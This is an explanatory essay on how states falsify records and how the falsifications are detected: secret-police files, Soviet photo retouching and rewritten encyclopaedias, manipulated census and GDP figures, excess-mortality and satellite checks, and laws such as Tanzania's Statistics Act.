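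Leaked lists lack even the context that a file provides. In 1992 the Czech activist Petr Cibulka published about 160,000 names of supposed collaborators with Czechoslovakia's secret police. One was Zdena Salivarová, a novelist who had spent years in Canada publishing books the regime had banned. She sued and won, but only after friends and readers had seen her name on the list. In 2005 a list of well over 100,000 names leaked from the Polish archive. It mixed officers and informers with people the secret police had merely considered recruiting, with no way to tell them apart.

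Secret-police files may also be forged. In the early 1980s Poland's secret police fabricated documents to portray Lech Wałęsa, the leader of the Solidarity trade union, as a paid informer. In 2016 a general's widow offered the state archive an older file on an informer code-named Bolek. The 1980s forgeries did not settle whether this file was genuine, so forensic experts examined the handwriting. They concluded in 2017 that Wałęsa had written the file's pledge and receipts in the 1970s. He still denies it.

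Cross-checking can catch many errors of this kind. A real informer's reports usually also appear in the files of the people they informed on, and payments leave receipts. To invent an informer convincingly, an officer would have had to forge matching material in files that colleagues also used. Cross-checking is less reliable where whole series of files are missing, and in Germany some of the missing papers are still in the bags of torn pages.

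The law can also protect people from a misleading file. Czechoslovakia's Constitutional Court ruled in November 1992 that vetting could not bar people whom the secret police had registered only as candidates for recruitment. A 1997 Polish law required politicians and judges to declare whether they had collaborated, and punished those whom a court found to have lied. In Germany, anyone who disputes an entry can have the archive attach their objection to the file.

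These safeguards do little if the people in power choose which files anyone sees. Romania left most of the Securitate's files with its successor, the new intelligence service, until the mid-2000s, and politicians accused one another of arranging convenient leaks. Arab Center Washington DC fears similar abuse in Syria, where the files name informers and a new government could use them to settle scores. Germany avoided this by giving the files to a separate commissioner, who ran the archive until the Bundesarchiv took over in 2021.

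### Whether opening the files helped democracy

In *Lustration Systems and Trust* (2012), Susanne Choi and Roman David tested how the treatment of compromised officials affects trust in government. Their surveys in the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland described an official with a compromised past and randomly varied details such as whether the government had dismissed him and whether he had confessed. Dismissal and confession each increased trust in the government. The random assignment makes this good evidence of cause and effect, but only for reactions to an imaginary official.

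Studies of real policies have found more mixed results. In *Building Trust and Democracy* (2017), Cynthia Horne compared twelve post-communist countries and found that more extensive vetting went with greater trust in public institutions, but not with greater trust between people. *Lustration Matters* (2016), by Peter Rožič and Yuliy Nisnevich, found lower corruption in post-communist countries that had adopted lustration. The countries that vetted most thoroughly also tended to reform their courts and join the European Union early, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from using the files.

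Milena Ang and Monika Nalepa propose in *Can Transitional Justice Improve the Quality of Representation in New Democracies?* (2019) that a former secret-police officer who knows a politician once informed can demand favours in return for silence, and that publishing the information ends that power. Their data on 84 countries broadly support the idea, although the benefit to representation depends on how severe the lustration is. Better representation does not guarantee that democracy survives. Poland vetted more people than Hungary, yet governments in both countries later weakened the independence of the courts.

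## Altering photographs, histories and encyclopaedias in the Soviet Union

An altered photograph can be harder to detect than a burned file, which often leaves a gap on the shelf that a later investigator can see. Most of what the photograph shows really happened, and the false part may be only a patch of wall or water where a person used to stand. Archivists would say that the photograph lacks integrity, but a viewer may be unable to tell without an earlier copy.

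Joseph Stalin's government altered photographs, histories and reference books for more than two decades. Much of the evidence comes from David King, a British graphic designer who published retouched Soviet pictures beside the originals in *The Commissar Vanishes* (1997). He began collecting after a visit to Moscow in 1970. While there, he asked for pictures of Leon Trotsky, who had led the 1917 revolution alongside Lenin and whom Stalin later exiled. The files under T held hundreds of pictures of Tolstoy, Turgenev and other famous Russians but none of Trotsky, according to King's account in Index on Censorship's *The Commissar Vanishes* (2017).

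### How retouchers removed a person

Retouchers worked with scalpels and airbrushes, according to The Photographers' Gallery's *David King* (2005). They cut a figure out of a print or painted over it, then made up the background it had hidden. If the victim stood at the end of a row, an editor could crop the picture. Removing someone from the middle took more work, and a Hoover Institution review of King's book notes that retouchers sometimes moved the remaining people to fill the gap. They replaced Lev Kamenev, a victim of the Moscow show trials, with a bush. When they removed the official Avel Yenukidze from a group portrait, they had to draw in the part of a neighbour's suit that he had covered. Painters also altered canvases, replacing Genrikh Yagoda, a former secret-police chief, with a jacket hanging on a railing.

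Nikolai Yezhov, one of Yagoda's successors, met the same end. In April 1937, while he was directing the mass arrests and executions of the Great Purge, he was photographed walking beside the new Moscow-Volga Canal with Stalin and two other leaders. He lost his post in late 1938, and the secret police arrested him the following April and shot him in February 1940. The newspapers never reported the arrest. In a later version of the photograph, the canal fills the space where he had walked. Cropping him out would have left Stalin at the very edge of the picture.

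A photograph taken in Leningrad in 1926 was altered repeatedly. It shows the party officials Nikolai Antipov, Stalin, Sergei Kirov and Nikolai Shvernik, and all four appear in a 1936 album about Kirov that King owned. The Independent printed the later versions side by side. Antipov and a chandelier are missing from the one published in 1940. Shvernik is also missing from the version in a 1949 biography of Stalin. Another version, which the newspaper does not date, shows Stalin alone.

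*How Photos Became a Weapon in Stalin's Great Purge* (Blakemore, 2018) says that each man disappeared from the photograph as he fell from favour, but this fits only Antipov, whom the secret police arrested in 1937. Kirov had died in 1934 and the party honoured him as a martyr, while Shvernik was the country's nominal head of state in 1949. Removing these two looks more like an effort to make Stalin prominent. Similarly, according to NewseumED's *Photographic Lies in Stalin's Russia*, an attendant pointed the way for Stalin at a party congress in 1930, and a magazine soon printed the scene without him.

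King wrote, in a passage Blakemore quotes, that a quiet word or telephone call from a "higher authority" was enough to make an editor drop every reference to a victim. King found no ministry or central studio in charge of the alterations.

### One history for everyone

In 1938 the party leadership used a textbook, the *Short Course* on the history of the Communist Party, both to provide a new history and to deal with the older ones still in circulation.

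The three authors struggled to keep the *Short Course*, the party's official history, up to date with the purge. The secret police arrested one of them, Vilhelm Knorin, in June 1937. The other two, Yemelian Yaroslavsky and Pyotr Pospelov, finished a second draft that November, but it was out of date by March 1938. As Brandenberger and Zelenov explain in *The Short Course on Party History*, the trial of the former party leader Nikolai Bukharin had by then produced confessions to a much larger conspiracy, and the authors had to add this conspiracy to their account of the party's past. Stalin disliked the fourth draft as well and spent the summer rewriting it himself.

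*Stalin's Master Narrative* (Brandenberger and Zelenov, 2019) compares the last draft of the *Short Course* with the published text and reports that Stalin's changes affected about 40% of the book. He cut so many passages about himself that Pospelov wrote to him to protest, according to *Stalin as historian* (Brandenberger, 2020). He also toned down the conspiracy and gave more of the credit to Lenin and the central party apparatus. These changes make it harder to believe Nikita Khrushchev, who led the country after Stalin and used the *Short Course* as proof of Stalin's vanity. The published book still flattered Stalin, but he seems to have cared at least as much about making the party leadership look indispensable.

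In November 1938 the Central Committee made the book the basis of all party education. Libraries and reading rooms across the country withdrew competing teaching material, so readers who doubted the book had little on the open shelves to check it against. School textbooks, films and museum displays had to follow its account. More than 40 million copies had circulated by 1956.

### Banned lists and replacement pages

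By then the censors had been clearing libraries for years and had trouble controlling the work. In a decree of June 1935, the party complained of an "uncontrolled and unmanageable purge" of books by supporters of Trotsky and his ally Grigory Zinoviev, in which people looted and destroyed library stock. According to *A list of shame* (2025), the party told libraries in the decree to remove only the titles on an attached list, under the supervision of the secret police and the censorship office, Glavlit. Libraries locked many banned books in closed sections instead of destroying them, so the state still had copies.

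Later the censors also withdrew books that attacked Trotsky, such as *Trotskyists: Enemies of the People*. King took this as an attempt to make it seem that Trotsky had never existed. But the *Short Course* denounced him at length, so the censors cannot have wanted total silence about him. They may have withdrawn some of the older attacks because these no longer matched the current charges. The Hoover Institution's review distinguishes Trotsky and Kamenev, who lost their revolutionary pasts but stayed in print as villains, from other leaders, including Yezhov, who vanished for decades.

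Encyclopaedias were harder to recall because subscribers had them at home. The fifth volume of the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia*'s second edition, which went to press in 1950, had an admiring article on Lavrentiy Beria, who had replaced Yezhov as head of the secret police. After Stalin died in March 1953, Beria's rivals arrested him and had him shot that December. The publishers then wrote to subscribers, recommending that they cut out pages 21 to 24 and a portrait "with scissors or a razor", leaving a margin on which to paste the enclosed new pages. iBookBinding's *Soviet Censorship Bookbinding Tutorial*, which translates the letter, estimates that the entry on the Bering Sea grew about tenfold to fill the space.

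The letter drew attention to the article that the publishers wanted to remove. The American magazine Time reported on it. In TheArticle's *The importance of being Bering*, a former colleague recalls that a professor in Budapest read the pages and deduced that Beria had become a non-person. The colleague remembers this as news, although the Soviet leadership had publicly denounced Beria months earlier. Collectors now look for copies of the volume that still contain the article.

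Replacing pages was easier before a book left the bindery. The ninth volume of the *Small Soviet Encyclopedia* went to press in March 1941 with a hostile entry calling Franklin Roosevelt a spokesman of the American bourgeoisie. Germany invaded in June, before the printers had finished the planned 90,000 copies. The remaining copies called Roosevelt an outstanding statesman. Abraham Brumberg, who edited the US government journal *Problems of Communism*, saw both versions and noticed that the new pages were browner than the rest.

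### Readers with ink and scissors

Fear led ordinary people to do much of the censoring themselves. Owning a picture of Trotsky was a crime, and during the purge a family could not know whose portrait would become dangerous next. People cut up their own books or blotted out faces with ink. New Zealand Geographic's *Time machine* describes teachers and librarians doing the same to the books in their care. Families even destroyed their own photographs of relatives who had been imprisoned.

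In 1934 the artist Alexander Rodchenko designed *Ten Years of Uzbekistan*, an album celebrating Soviet rule there, with portraits of the republic's leaders. Stalin purged many of those leaders in 1937, which made the album illegal, so Rodchenko had to cover their faces in his copy with thick black ink. King photographed this copy in 1984 and then took many years to find an undamaged one.

Defacing books by hand cost the state almost nothing and extended censorship to private shelves that censors had no time to inspect. But it hid much less than retouching, since anyone who opened the book could see that a person had been blacked out. Stuttaford (2010), in *King & the Commissars*, interprets the blacked-out faces as a warning, a reproach and insurance for the owner.

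### The copies that survived

Falsification on this scale required the government to control every printing press, recall old copies, and frighten people into destroying the copies that officials could not find. It had much less power to do these things abroad, so a purge that threatened nearly every copy inside the Soviet Union could not reach the copies elsewhere. In the 1920s the Comintern, the Moscow-led organization of communist parties, had shipped huge quantities of illustrated books and journals to the West. King found them decades later in the basements of second-hand booksellers. Trotsky's former comrades in Europe brought out photographs from envelopes unopened for decades, and his grandson in Mexico City had more. The undamaged Uzbekistan album turned up in Berlin, according to *Now you see him* in Maclean's.

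King's collection grew to more than 250,000 items. *The vanished and the defaced* (Adams, 2014) points out that King's book was possible only because some unaltered originals had survived in print. Even so, according to the Hoover Institution's review, supposedly well-informed Western admirers of the Soviet Union failed to notice that several members of Stalin's Politburo, the party's top committee, had vanished. The review also argues that researchers would doubtless have accepted a retouched picture if no other version had survived.

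Some records were false from the start, so older copies could not expose them. Stalin's old comrade Sergo Ordzhonikidze died of a gunshot wound in 1937, either by suicide or murder. The health commissar and three leading doctors signed a post-mortem that attributed his death to a heart attack. Painters also showed Stalin at revolutionary events he had never attended, so there was no original photograph to find. The government could also suppress findings before publication, as it did with the 1937 census.

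### Why the retouching was often crude

King wonders why so much of the retouching was poor. In a passage that the newsletter Glacial Errata reprints, he observes that good work depended on the retoucher's skill and time. AI image generators have largely removed those limits. He also asks whether the authorities wanted readers to notice the gap and be afraid, and suggests that some retouchers may have deliberately left a trace as a reminder that the victim might return.

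Haste and lack of skill explain more of the evidence than deliberate warning does. In The New York Review of Books, the novelist Tatyana Tolstaya describes two photographs taken about half a minute apart. In one, a man has snow on his collar. In the other, the collar is black because the retouchers removed the figure beside him and forgot to paint the snow back in. It is hard to see how a missing patch of snow could threaten anyone. The retouching also varied in quality, as one would expect if many editors were acting separately on telephoned instructions. Yezhov's disappearance would have made as good a warning as any, yet the water that replaced him is far more convincing.

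Soviet retouching was also still clumsy in the 1970s, after the terror had ended. Retouchers faded one cosmonaut into a pillar and another into an aeroplane window, though both men had apparently suffered nothing worse than dismissal. Blakemore reports that the historian Jan Plamper found "tremendous anxiety, lest something go awry" in the paperwork on retouching Stalin's portraits. People working under that pressure had little reason to leave flaws on purpose.

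Some crude deletions may still have been deliberate warnings. If the orders were spoken, historians should not expect to find them in writing. Bad retouching is also easier to spot than good retouching, so the surviving examples may make the average look worse than it was. A botched deletion could also frighten people unintentionally, because many readers remembered the missing man and knew what had probably happened to him.

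### Partial corrections after Stalin

Khrushchev attacked the *Short Course* in his speech to the February 1956 party congress, and the party withdrew it from circulation. Officials also began clearing the names of some of Stalin's victims, but they gave some families false dates of death because the secret police had also falsified their internal records.

Editors were unsure how far they could go in correcting the record. In 1964 a local party history reprinted a 1920s photograph that included Faizulla Khodzhayev, an Uzbek leader whom Stalin's government had executed in 1938. The authorities were still considering whether to clear him. The editors kept him in the picture but had most of his face covered with a large painted beard. Trotsky still could not be shown, and a 1967 book of Lenin photographs included a scene in Red Square with both him and Kamenev removed.

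After Khrushchev fell in 1964, Soviet historians avoided criticizing the *Short Course* for more than twenty years. In 1982 The Christian Science Monitor reported that a new edition of the official encyclopaedia left out Stalin's purges (*Stalin's purges omitted in new Soviet encyclopedia*). In 1983 a secret order required the keepers of banned collections to destroy all their Russian-language books published abroad, according to *Censorship of art books in the Soviet Union*.

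The next corrections came under Mikhail Gorbachev. In 1988 the historian Nikolai Maslov began publishing archival findings about the *Short Course*, and the country's main library closed its largest restricted collection. By then the old retouched photographs were falling out of use. As in 1956, the corrections began when party leaders allowed them, although foreign libraries and private albums had held contrary evidence for decades.

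Correcting the reference books took longer. In 1989, Party officials were still pressing the encyclopaedia's editors to praise Lenin. Two years later the editors could write what they liked, but the head of their history department could not always find historians able to write the new entries. "We want to tell the truth, but we don't know where it lies anymore," he said in the Los Angeles Times article *When Facts Become Fiction* (1991). King's photographs of Trotsky reached Moscow's Gulag museum in 2013, though Russia has since restricted access to many records of the camps.

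## Falsified official statistics and how they are detected

Soviet census takers counted the population on 6 January 1937. Five weeks later Ivan Kraval, the head of the statistics office, sent Stalin a total of 162,003,225. Stalin had already told a party congress that the country had 168 million people at the end of 1933. *The Failure of Demographic Statistics* (Tolts, 2001) gives the office's own estimate for that date as about 160.5 million. Mikhail Kurman, a statistician at the office, recalled that Stalin had added about eight million himself and told the head of the office that he knew which figure to give.

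Forced collectivization and the famine of 1932–33 had killed about seven million people, but Kraval could hardly write that to Stalin. His *Report on the Census* (1937) blamed the gap between the census count and earlier estimates on local registration offices, whose poor records of births and deaths it said had inflated the estimates. It also pointed out that the Soviet population was growing faster than Britain's or Germany's. The report came closest to the truth when it noted that population counts were low in the regions where "kulaks", the regime's word for better-off peasants, had resisted collectivization most fiercely.

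On 26 September *Pravda* published a government statement that the census had involved "crude violations of the principles of statistical science", as von Geldern recounts in *The Lost Census*. A firing squad shot Kraval the same day, according to Statmuseum's *Censuses on the brink of the War*. By 1939 the regime had executed three successive heads of the statistics office and arrested many of their staff. Yet the census was a good one, and demographers who later worked through the surviving results raised its total by less than 0.5%.

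### Where officials can bend a figure

The government held a new census in January 1939, and Stalin announced a population of 170 million before the results were in. Tolts's *The Results of the 1939 Soviet Census* traces how the statisticians reached 170.6 million. The instructions to census takers made it possible to count some people twice. Officials then added people from "control forms", which were meant to catch anyone the count had missed, and raised the total by another 1% for people supposedly still missing. The demographer Andrei Volkov put the real count at 167.6 million, though other estimates run as high as 168.9 million. If Volkov was right, the country still had fewer people in 1939 than Stalin had claimed for 1933.

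The statisticians also moved the forms of 758,743 people, apparently prisoners in Russian labour camps, into the population counts for Ukraine and Kazakhstan. This hid some of the losses in those two republics and made the camps look less crowded. The prisoners added to Kazakhstan made up 6.1% of its official population.

The 1939 falsification took place partly during *collection* and partly during *aggregation*, when officials add up the data. Aggregation is risky even for the regime, because each level of a bureaucracy can exaggerate what the level below reported. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials who were afraid of missing Mao's targets invented large harvests, and their superiors inflated them further. *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting* (Chan, Frey and colleagues, 2019) puts reported grain output for 1958 at 50% above the real harvest. The government sold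 grain abroad based on those figures, and about 30 million people died in the famine that followed.

Officials can produce the figure they want by changing its definition, without anyone miscounting. In 1967 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev declared that life expectancy had reached 70, although it had been falling since 1965. The statistics office normally calculated life expectancy over two years, which would have given 69, but it used the twelve months from mid-1970 to mid-1971 instead and got 70. It later published a four-year average of 69.50, which also rounds to 70.

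An agency can also inflate growth by *revising* the previous year's figure downward. If output rises from 100 to 103, growth is 3%. If the agency later lowers the previous year's figure to 99, growth becomes about 4% with no change to the new figure.

Finally, officials can control which figures are released. The Soviet infant mortality rate rose from 26.4 to 31.4 per 1,000 births between 1973 and 1976, and the statistical office stopped publishing it. For years the statistical yearbook repeated the statement that only 3.2% of newborns died before the age of five. Figures for mortality by age still appeared occasionally for Belorussia and the Baltic republics, where they looked better.

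### Measuring growth from space

Historians could reconstruct the 1939 falsification because the paperwork survived. While a regime is still in power, outsiders usually need a measurement it does not control. For economic output, they can use satellite records of light at night, because towns get brighter as they grow richer and a finance ministry cannot easily alter what a foreign satellite records.

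In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) compared dictatorships with democracies using each country's average brightness at night and its government-reported gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces in a year. The sample covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study. The brightness data came from a US military weather satellite programme, the GDP figures from the World Bank, and the ratings of political freedom from Freedom House.

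In simplified form, he estimated this equation for country *i* in year *t*:

ln(GDP_it) = a_i + b_t + α ln(L_it) + β A_it + γ [A_it × ln(L_it)] + e_it

*L* is brightness and *A* measures how autocratic the country is. The term *a_i* accounts for lasting differences between countries, such as size, and *b_t* accounts for anything that affects every country in a given year, such as a world recession or a new satellite. The error term *e_it* is the variation the equation does not explain. Because GDP and brightness are both in logarithms, α + γA is an elasticity, the percentage change in reported GDP that goes with a 1% change in brightness.

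The test depends on γ, which measures how much more reported GDP rises with light in dictatorships than in democracies. If all governments reported honestly, and light tracked output equally well under all of them, γ would be zero. Suppose a 10% increase in light goes with 3% more reported GDP in a democracy and 4.05% more in a dictatorship. The dictatorship is then reporting 35% more growth for the same increase in light, which is about what Martinez estimated for autocracies.

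This does not mean that a dictatorship's GDP is 35% too high. A country that really grows by 3% a year would report about 4.05%, which sounds like a modest exaggeration, but it compounds. After twenty years an economy that started at 100 has reached 181, while the official figure is 221. Reported GDP is then about 22% too high:

(1.0405 / 1.03)^20 ≈ 1.22

The adjustment also changes which countries seem to have grown fastest. In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy (2022), Martinez said that it raises the number of democracies among the period's twenty fastest-growing economies from five in the official figures to ten.

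### Whether the lights show lying

A larger elasticity in dictatorships could have causes other than falsification. Their economies may rely more on farming or mining, which produce little light, or their people may have less access to electricity. Martinez's earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2018), tests for differences in economic structure, electrification, urbanization, income and statistical capacity, as well as changes of satellite, and finds that none of them removes the gap.

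His better evidence is that the gap grows when governments have more reason to exaggerate. It was larger in years of weak growth and in the year before an election. Among poor countries that had qualified for cheap World Bank loans, it appeared only after national income passed the eligibility limit, when reporting a low income no longer helped them get the loans. Differences in street lighting are unlikely to explain that timing.

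Among the parts of GDP, Martinez found the gap in investment and government spending, for which the statistics office relies largely on the government's own figures. He found no gap in exports and imports, which trading partners also record, or in private consumption, which household surveys can check. One would expect this pattern if officials falsify the figures that others cannot check. But it could also appear if a dictatorship really spends the money on projects that add little light, so it supports his explanation without proving it.

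Chan and colleagues object to assuming the same elasticity for every country, because latitude, habits of electricity use and much else affect how brightly a country shines. They estimated a separate relationship for each of 132 countries and found less manipulation. However, if a government exaggerates every year's growth by the same proportion, the exaggeration becomes part of that country's estimated elasticity, so their method is likely to miss the steady lying that Martinez was looking for.

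The study also looked for political rewards. Growth overstated by 1% preceded a rise of about 0.5% in voters' support for the government, but only in democracies. Dictators may overstate growth for other audiences, such as lenders and their own generals.

The satellite data themselves have problems. *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth* (Gibson, Kim and Li, 2024) found that the relationship between light and GDP in counties in China and the United States and districts in Indonesia varies with the size of the area, the period and the satellite. Most of the signal came from newly lit land, and little came from land that was already lit and grew brighter. The older satellites, whose data Martinez used, drifted in their orbits, and changes in their sensitivity were not recorded. In the United States, light has been declining while GDP keeps growing.

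Gibson and colleagues did not test the difference between dictatorships and democracies. Measurement errors could create that difference only if they varied with the type of government. The American case shows how this could happen, since rich countries are mostly democracies and may be adding less light for each dollar of growth. Martinez's checks on income make this less likely to explain the whole gap. The size of the exaggeration is still uncertain. His 2018 draft, which covered fewer countries and years, put it at 15 to 30% in the most autocratic regimes. Both this estimate and his later one are averages, so they cannot show that a particular government lied in a particular year.

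*Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) applies the method within China, comparing each city's rank by brightness with its rank by reported GDP. A city that is fortieth in brightness but twenty-fifth in GDP scores +15, a sign of possible exaggeration. Cities exaggerated less where social media articles disclosed actual GDP figures, but there was no such link for articles about the economy without figures. The association may not be causal, since cities with more honest officials may simply publish more.

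### Counting deaths without trusting the cause

An outside measure of deaths may come from another office of the same government. A health ministry can leave COVID-19 off a death certificate, but families still need the certificate to bury the person and settle the estate, so the total number of deaths is much harder to hide than the number from one disease.

*Excess mortality* is the number of deaths recorded in a period minus the number that earlier trends would predict:

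excess deaths = D − B

Here *D* is recorded deaths and *B* is the predicted number, or baseline. Dividing the excess by the official COVID-19 toll gives a rough measure of how much the toll leaves out.

Russia registered about 1.80 million deaths in 2019, 2.14 million in 2020 and 2.44 million in 2021. That is 0.34 million more deaths in 2020 than in 2019, and 0.64 million more in 2021 than in 2019, or 0.98 million in total. The government's coronavirus task force had reported about 309,000 COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2021, less than a third of that total. The registration figures came from Russia's own statistics agency, which also published a much higher count of COVID-19 deaths than the task force did.

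The difference is not a count of concealed deaths, because it also includes people who died because hospitals were full and is reduced by the deaths from accidents and flu that lockdowns prevented. The task force also counted only people for whom doctors named the virus as the main cause, and many patients were never tested. Choosing a baseline also requires judgement, but no reasonable choice would bring Russia's excess close to 309,000.

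India is harder to judge because many deaths there used to go unregistered. The World Health Organization estimated 4.7 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, about ten times the official toll of 481,000. The Indian government rejected the estimate, which relied on a statistical model. In 2025 it published registration figures showing 10.2 million deaths in 2021, about 2.1 million more than in 2020, while the official COVID-19 toll for 2021 was about 330,000. Registration may have improved, but probably not enough in a single year to explain most of the increase.

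A government can also use the method to check its own figures. In May 2021 Peru reviewed its death records and raised its official COVID-19 death toll from about 69,000 to more than 180,000. For a while this gave it the world's highest reported death rate from the disease.

### Looking for invented digits

When no second measurement exists, an investigator can look for signs of invention in the numbers themselves. Benford's law describes how often each first digit *d* appears in many collections of figures that range from very small to very large:

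P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

In many sets of real figures, about 30% of the numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. People who make up numbers tend to spread the first digits more evenly and to favor some last digits over others. After Iran's disputed presidential election in 2009, the political scientists Bernd Beber and Alexandra Scacco examined the government's 116 published vote counts for candidates in each province. They found too many ending in 7 and too few ending in 5.

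These tests often raise false alarms. After the 2020 US election, people posted charts showing that Joe Biden's vote counts in Chicago did not follow Benford's law. Chicago's precincts are similar in size, so the counts cover too narrow a range for the law to apply.

Digit tests can also miss a large fraud. If data follow Benford's law and an official multiplies every entry by 1.35, the first digits still follow it. A single invented total, like Stalin's 168 million, cannot be tested this way. Anyone who knows the test can also generate digits that pass. A strange pattern is a good reason to ask for the underlying records, but it is weak evidence of fraud without them.

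### The dispute over Chinese growth

China reported growth of 5.0% for 2025, in line with its target of about 5%. Economists have long suspected that its figures are too smooth. *Is China Really Growing at 5 Percent?* (Barcelona, Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues, 2025) combines industrial production, retail sales, property data, other countries' exports to China and other data into an alternative measure of growth. By this measure, growth fell by five percentage points between early 2014 and early 2015 and then recovered by about as much, while the official figures barely moved.

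Since the pandemic began in 2020, however, the two measures have moved closely together, and both showed growth of about 5% in late 2024. The four economists, who work at the US Federal Reserve Board, concluded that China had not recently been overstating its growth. Strong exports and factory output made up for weak consumption and the collapse in property.

*China's Economy* (2025), by the research consultancy Rhodium Group, estimates that the economy grew by 2.4 to 2.8% in 2024 and 2.5 to 3.0% in 2025, well below the official rate of about 5%. Rhodium thinks that the overstatement since 2022 has left China's real GDP about 11% below the official level. Most of the gap is in investment. Official figures show spending on buildings and equipment falling by 8% in the third quarter of 2025, yet in the GDP accounts investment added 0.9 percentage points to growth. Rhodium also doubts that an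 economy could grow by 5% a year through ten consecutive quarters of falling prices.

Both estimates have weaknesses. Barcelona and colleagues assume that official GDP is informative about the long-run trend, and use the other data mainly to measure fluctuations around it. If officials added two percentage points to growth every year, much of the exaggeration could be counted as part of the trend and missed. Rhodium relies heavily on investment figures that overstated investment in the past and that it describes as falling suspiciously fast. These figures also measure something slightly different from investment in GDP, though Rhodium does not think the difference is large enough to explain the gap.

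The Bank of Finland's estimate lies between the two, about one percentage point below the official growth figure for 2025 (Econbrowser, *Official GDP vs. Alternatives*, 2026). The bank put growth in the last quarter at 3.3%, compared with the official 4.5%. *The China Cyclical Activity Tracker*, from the San Francisco Fed, also found activity below trend over 2025. One of its series uses only other countries' reported exports to China, which Chinese statisticians cannot change, but trade disputes have probably made it less reliable since about 2018.

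There is strong evidence that China's official growth figures were too smooth in the 2010s, but nobody has shown that they overstated growth in every year of the decade. The outside estimates for 2025 are below the official figure, but they differ from one another by more than a percentage point. Local officials may also be responsible for some of the exaggeration. In December 2025 the *People's Daily* quoted Xi Jinping telling them to stop inflating growth to win promotion.

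### Pressure on statisticians in a democracy

Elected governments also want favorable figures. In 2011 Argentina reported inflation of around 10% when independent sources put it at 25% or more, and the economist Alberto Cavallo exposed the manipulation using prices from online shops. Turkey's inflation figures have faced similar doubts. Democracies differ from autocracies mainly in that more people can check official figures and publicly dispute false ones.

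On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000. President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. Without producing evidence, he said the figures were "rigged" to make him and the Republicans look bad, and accused her of inflating job numbers before the 2024 election to help the Democrats.

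The bureau revises its figures because many employers answer its survey late, but these revisions were unusually large. The charge about the election is doubtful because in August 2024, less than three months before the vote, the bureau announced that it had probably overcounted jobs by 818,000, which was bad news for the Democrats. William Beach, whom Trump appointed commissioner in his first term, said the commissioner does not see the monthly figures until the staff have finished them.

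To lead the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Trump nominated E. J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation who had suggested suspending the monthly jobs report. He withdrew the nomination at the end of September 2025 after Antoni failed to win enough Senate support, and in January 2026 he chose Brett Matsumoto, an economist from the bureau itself. Under an acting commissioner, the bureau had kept publishing bad news, reporting in September 2025 that the country had lost jobs in June, the first monthly loss since 2020.

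That month the bureau also estimated that it had overcounted jobs by 911,000 in the year to March 2025. The estimate came from its annual check against unemployment insurance records, which employers file with the states and which cover more than 95% of jobs. The White House took the correction as proof that the bureau had failed, but because of this check, a commissioner who invented monthly figures would later have to explain why they differed from the records.

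None of this suggests that anyone has falsified the American figures. The dismissal may still affect them, since staff now know that their chief can be fired over an unwelcome number. Econbrowser, an economics blog, warned in February 2026 that more pressure of this kind could leave Americans as unsure about their economy as observers of China are about China's. Unlike Kraval, McEntarfer could defend her work in public after her dismissal.

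### When the outside measure disappears

A regime that learns how outsiders detected its false statistics can stop publishing the data they used. Belarus stopped publishing monthly deaths after June 2020. By then its figures showed nearly 6,000 more deaths than usual, while its official COVID-19 toll was about 400. Those figures are enough to show that Belarus undercounted COVID-19 deaths in the first months of the pandemic, but deaths in the much larger waves that followed can only be estimated with models. Russia and China have also stopped publishing some revealing statistics.

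Governments have less control over foreign satellites and trading partners' customs records than over their own statistics. These sources can help measure output and trade, but satellites cannot count infant deaths or suicides. Martinez told the Harris School that a catastrophe is hard to hide, and gave Venezuela's economic collapse as an example. However, villagers in the Soviet famine could see their neighbours dying but could not tell whether the national toll was one million or seven million.

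Gaps in published statistics are suggestive, but they can mislead. Foreign demographers noticed at once when Soviet population data began to disappear from publication in the mid-1970s, but they could not tell from the gaps why each set of figures was missing. Tolts later found that officials had withheld infant mortality for political reasons, while the armed forces had insisted on hiding the population's age and sex structure because they thought it revealed military strength.

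Even an accurate accusation of falsification may not be believed if nobody can check it. In 1951 a former head of a Soviet regional statistics office, writing in Munich as "P. Galin", described how officials had used the control forms to inflate the 1939 census. Another émigré, the economist Vasily Marchenko, replied that falsifying a census was too complicated and risky even for the Soviet authorities. Most specialists agreed with Marchenko until the archives opened almost forty years later.

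## Laws that make the state the only source of data

The émigrés who argued about the 1939 census could not settle the matter because nobody outside the Soviet government had counted the population. Governments today face more competing figures. They cannot stop foreign satellites from measuring lights at night, but most of these figures come from people inside the country who interview households, record shop prices or count house sales, and those people are subject to the government's laws.

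A government can block independent data by requiring a licence for any survey, which tells it who is asking questions and lets it refuse them. It can require approval before publication, which is especially damaging to opinion polls because a poll released after the election is of little use. It can also prosecute people who publish figures that contradict its own. Private data firms often depend on official goodwill, so a ministry may only need to order them to stop. Officials can also file criminal complaints against individual researchers or ban them from travelling, which frightens others who do the same work.

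### Tanzania's Statistics Act

Tanzania's parliament passed a Statistics Act in 2015. Human Rights Watch's *Tanzania Drops Threat of Prison Over Publishing Independent Statistics* reports that the Act made it a crime to publish "false official statistics" or information that would distort the facts. The National Bureau of Statistics, which compiles the official figures, tried to reassure critics in *What the Statistics Act 2015 Stands For*. It said that the Act covered only official statistics and that research institutes and charities could go on publishing their own.

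In August 2017 the market research company GeoPoll published television audience figures without the approval of Tanzania's statistics bureau. The bureau said the figures were not official statistics because GeoPoll had not followed the required methods. By the bureau's own account of the statistics law, the law should therefore not have applied to them. But Media Ownership Monitor's *Controlling Facts and Figures* reports that GeoPoll had to close its Tanzanian operations for months, and resolved the matter only after its chief executive met the information minister in April 2018.

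In November 2017 Tanzanian police detained Zitto Kabwe, an opposition member of parliament, after he questioned the central bank's economic growth figures in a speech, then released him without charge. In 2018 the research organization Twaweza published a poll showing that President John Magufuli's approval rating had fallen by more than 40 percentage points from its level after his election. The government sent Twaweza's director, Aidan Eyakuze, a threatening letter and confiscated his passport, according to the Center for Global Development's *Tanzania Outlaws Fact-checking, Seeks World Bank Aid to Create New Facts* (2018).

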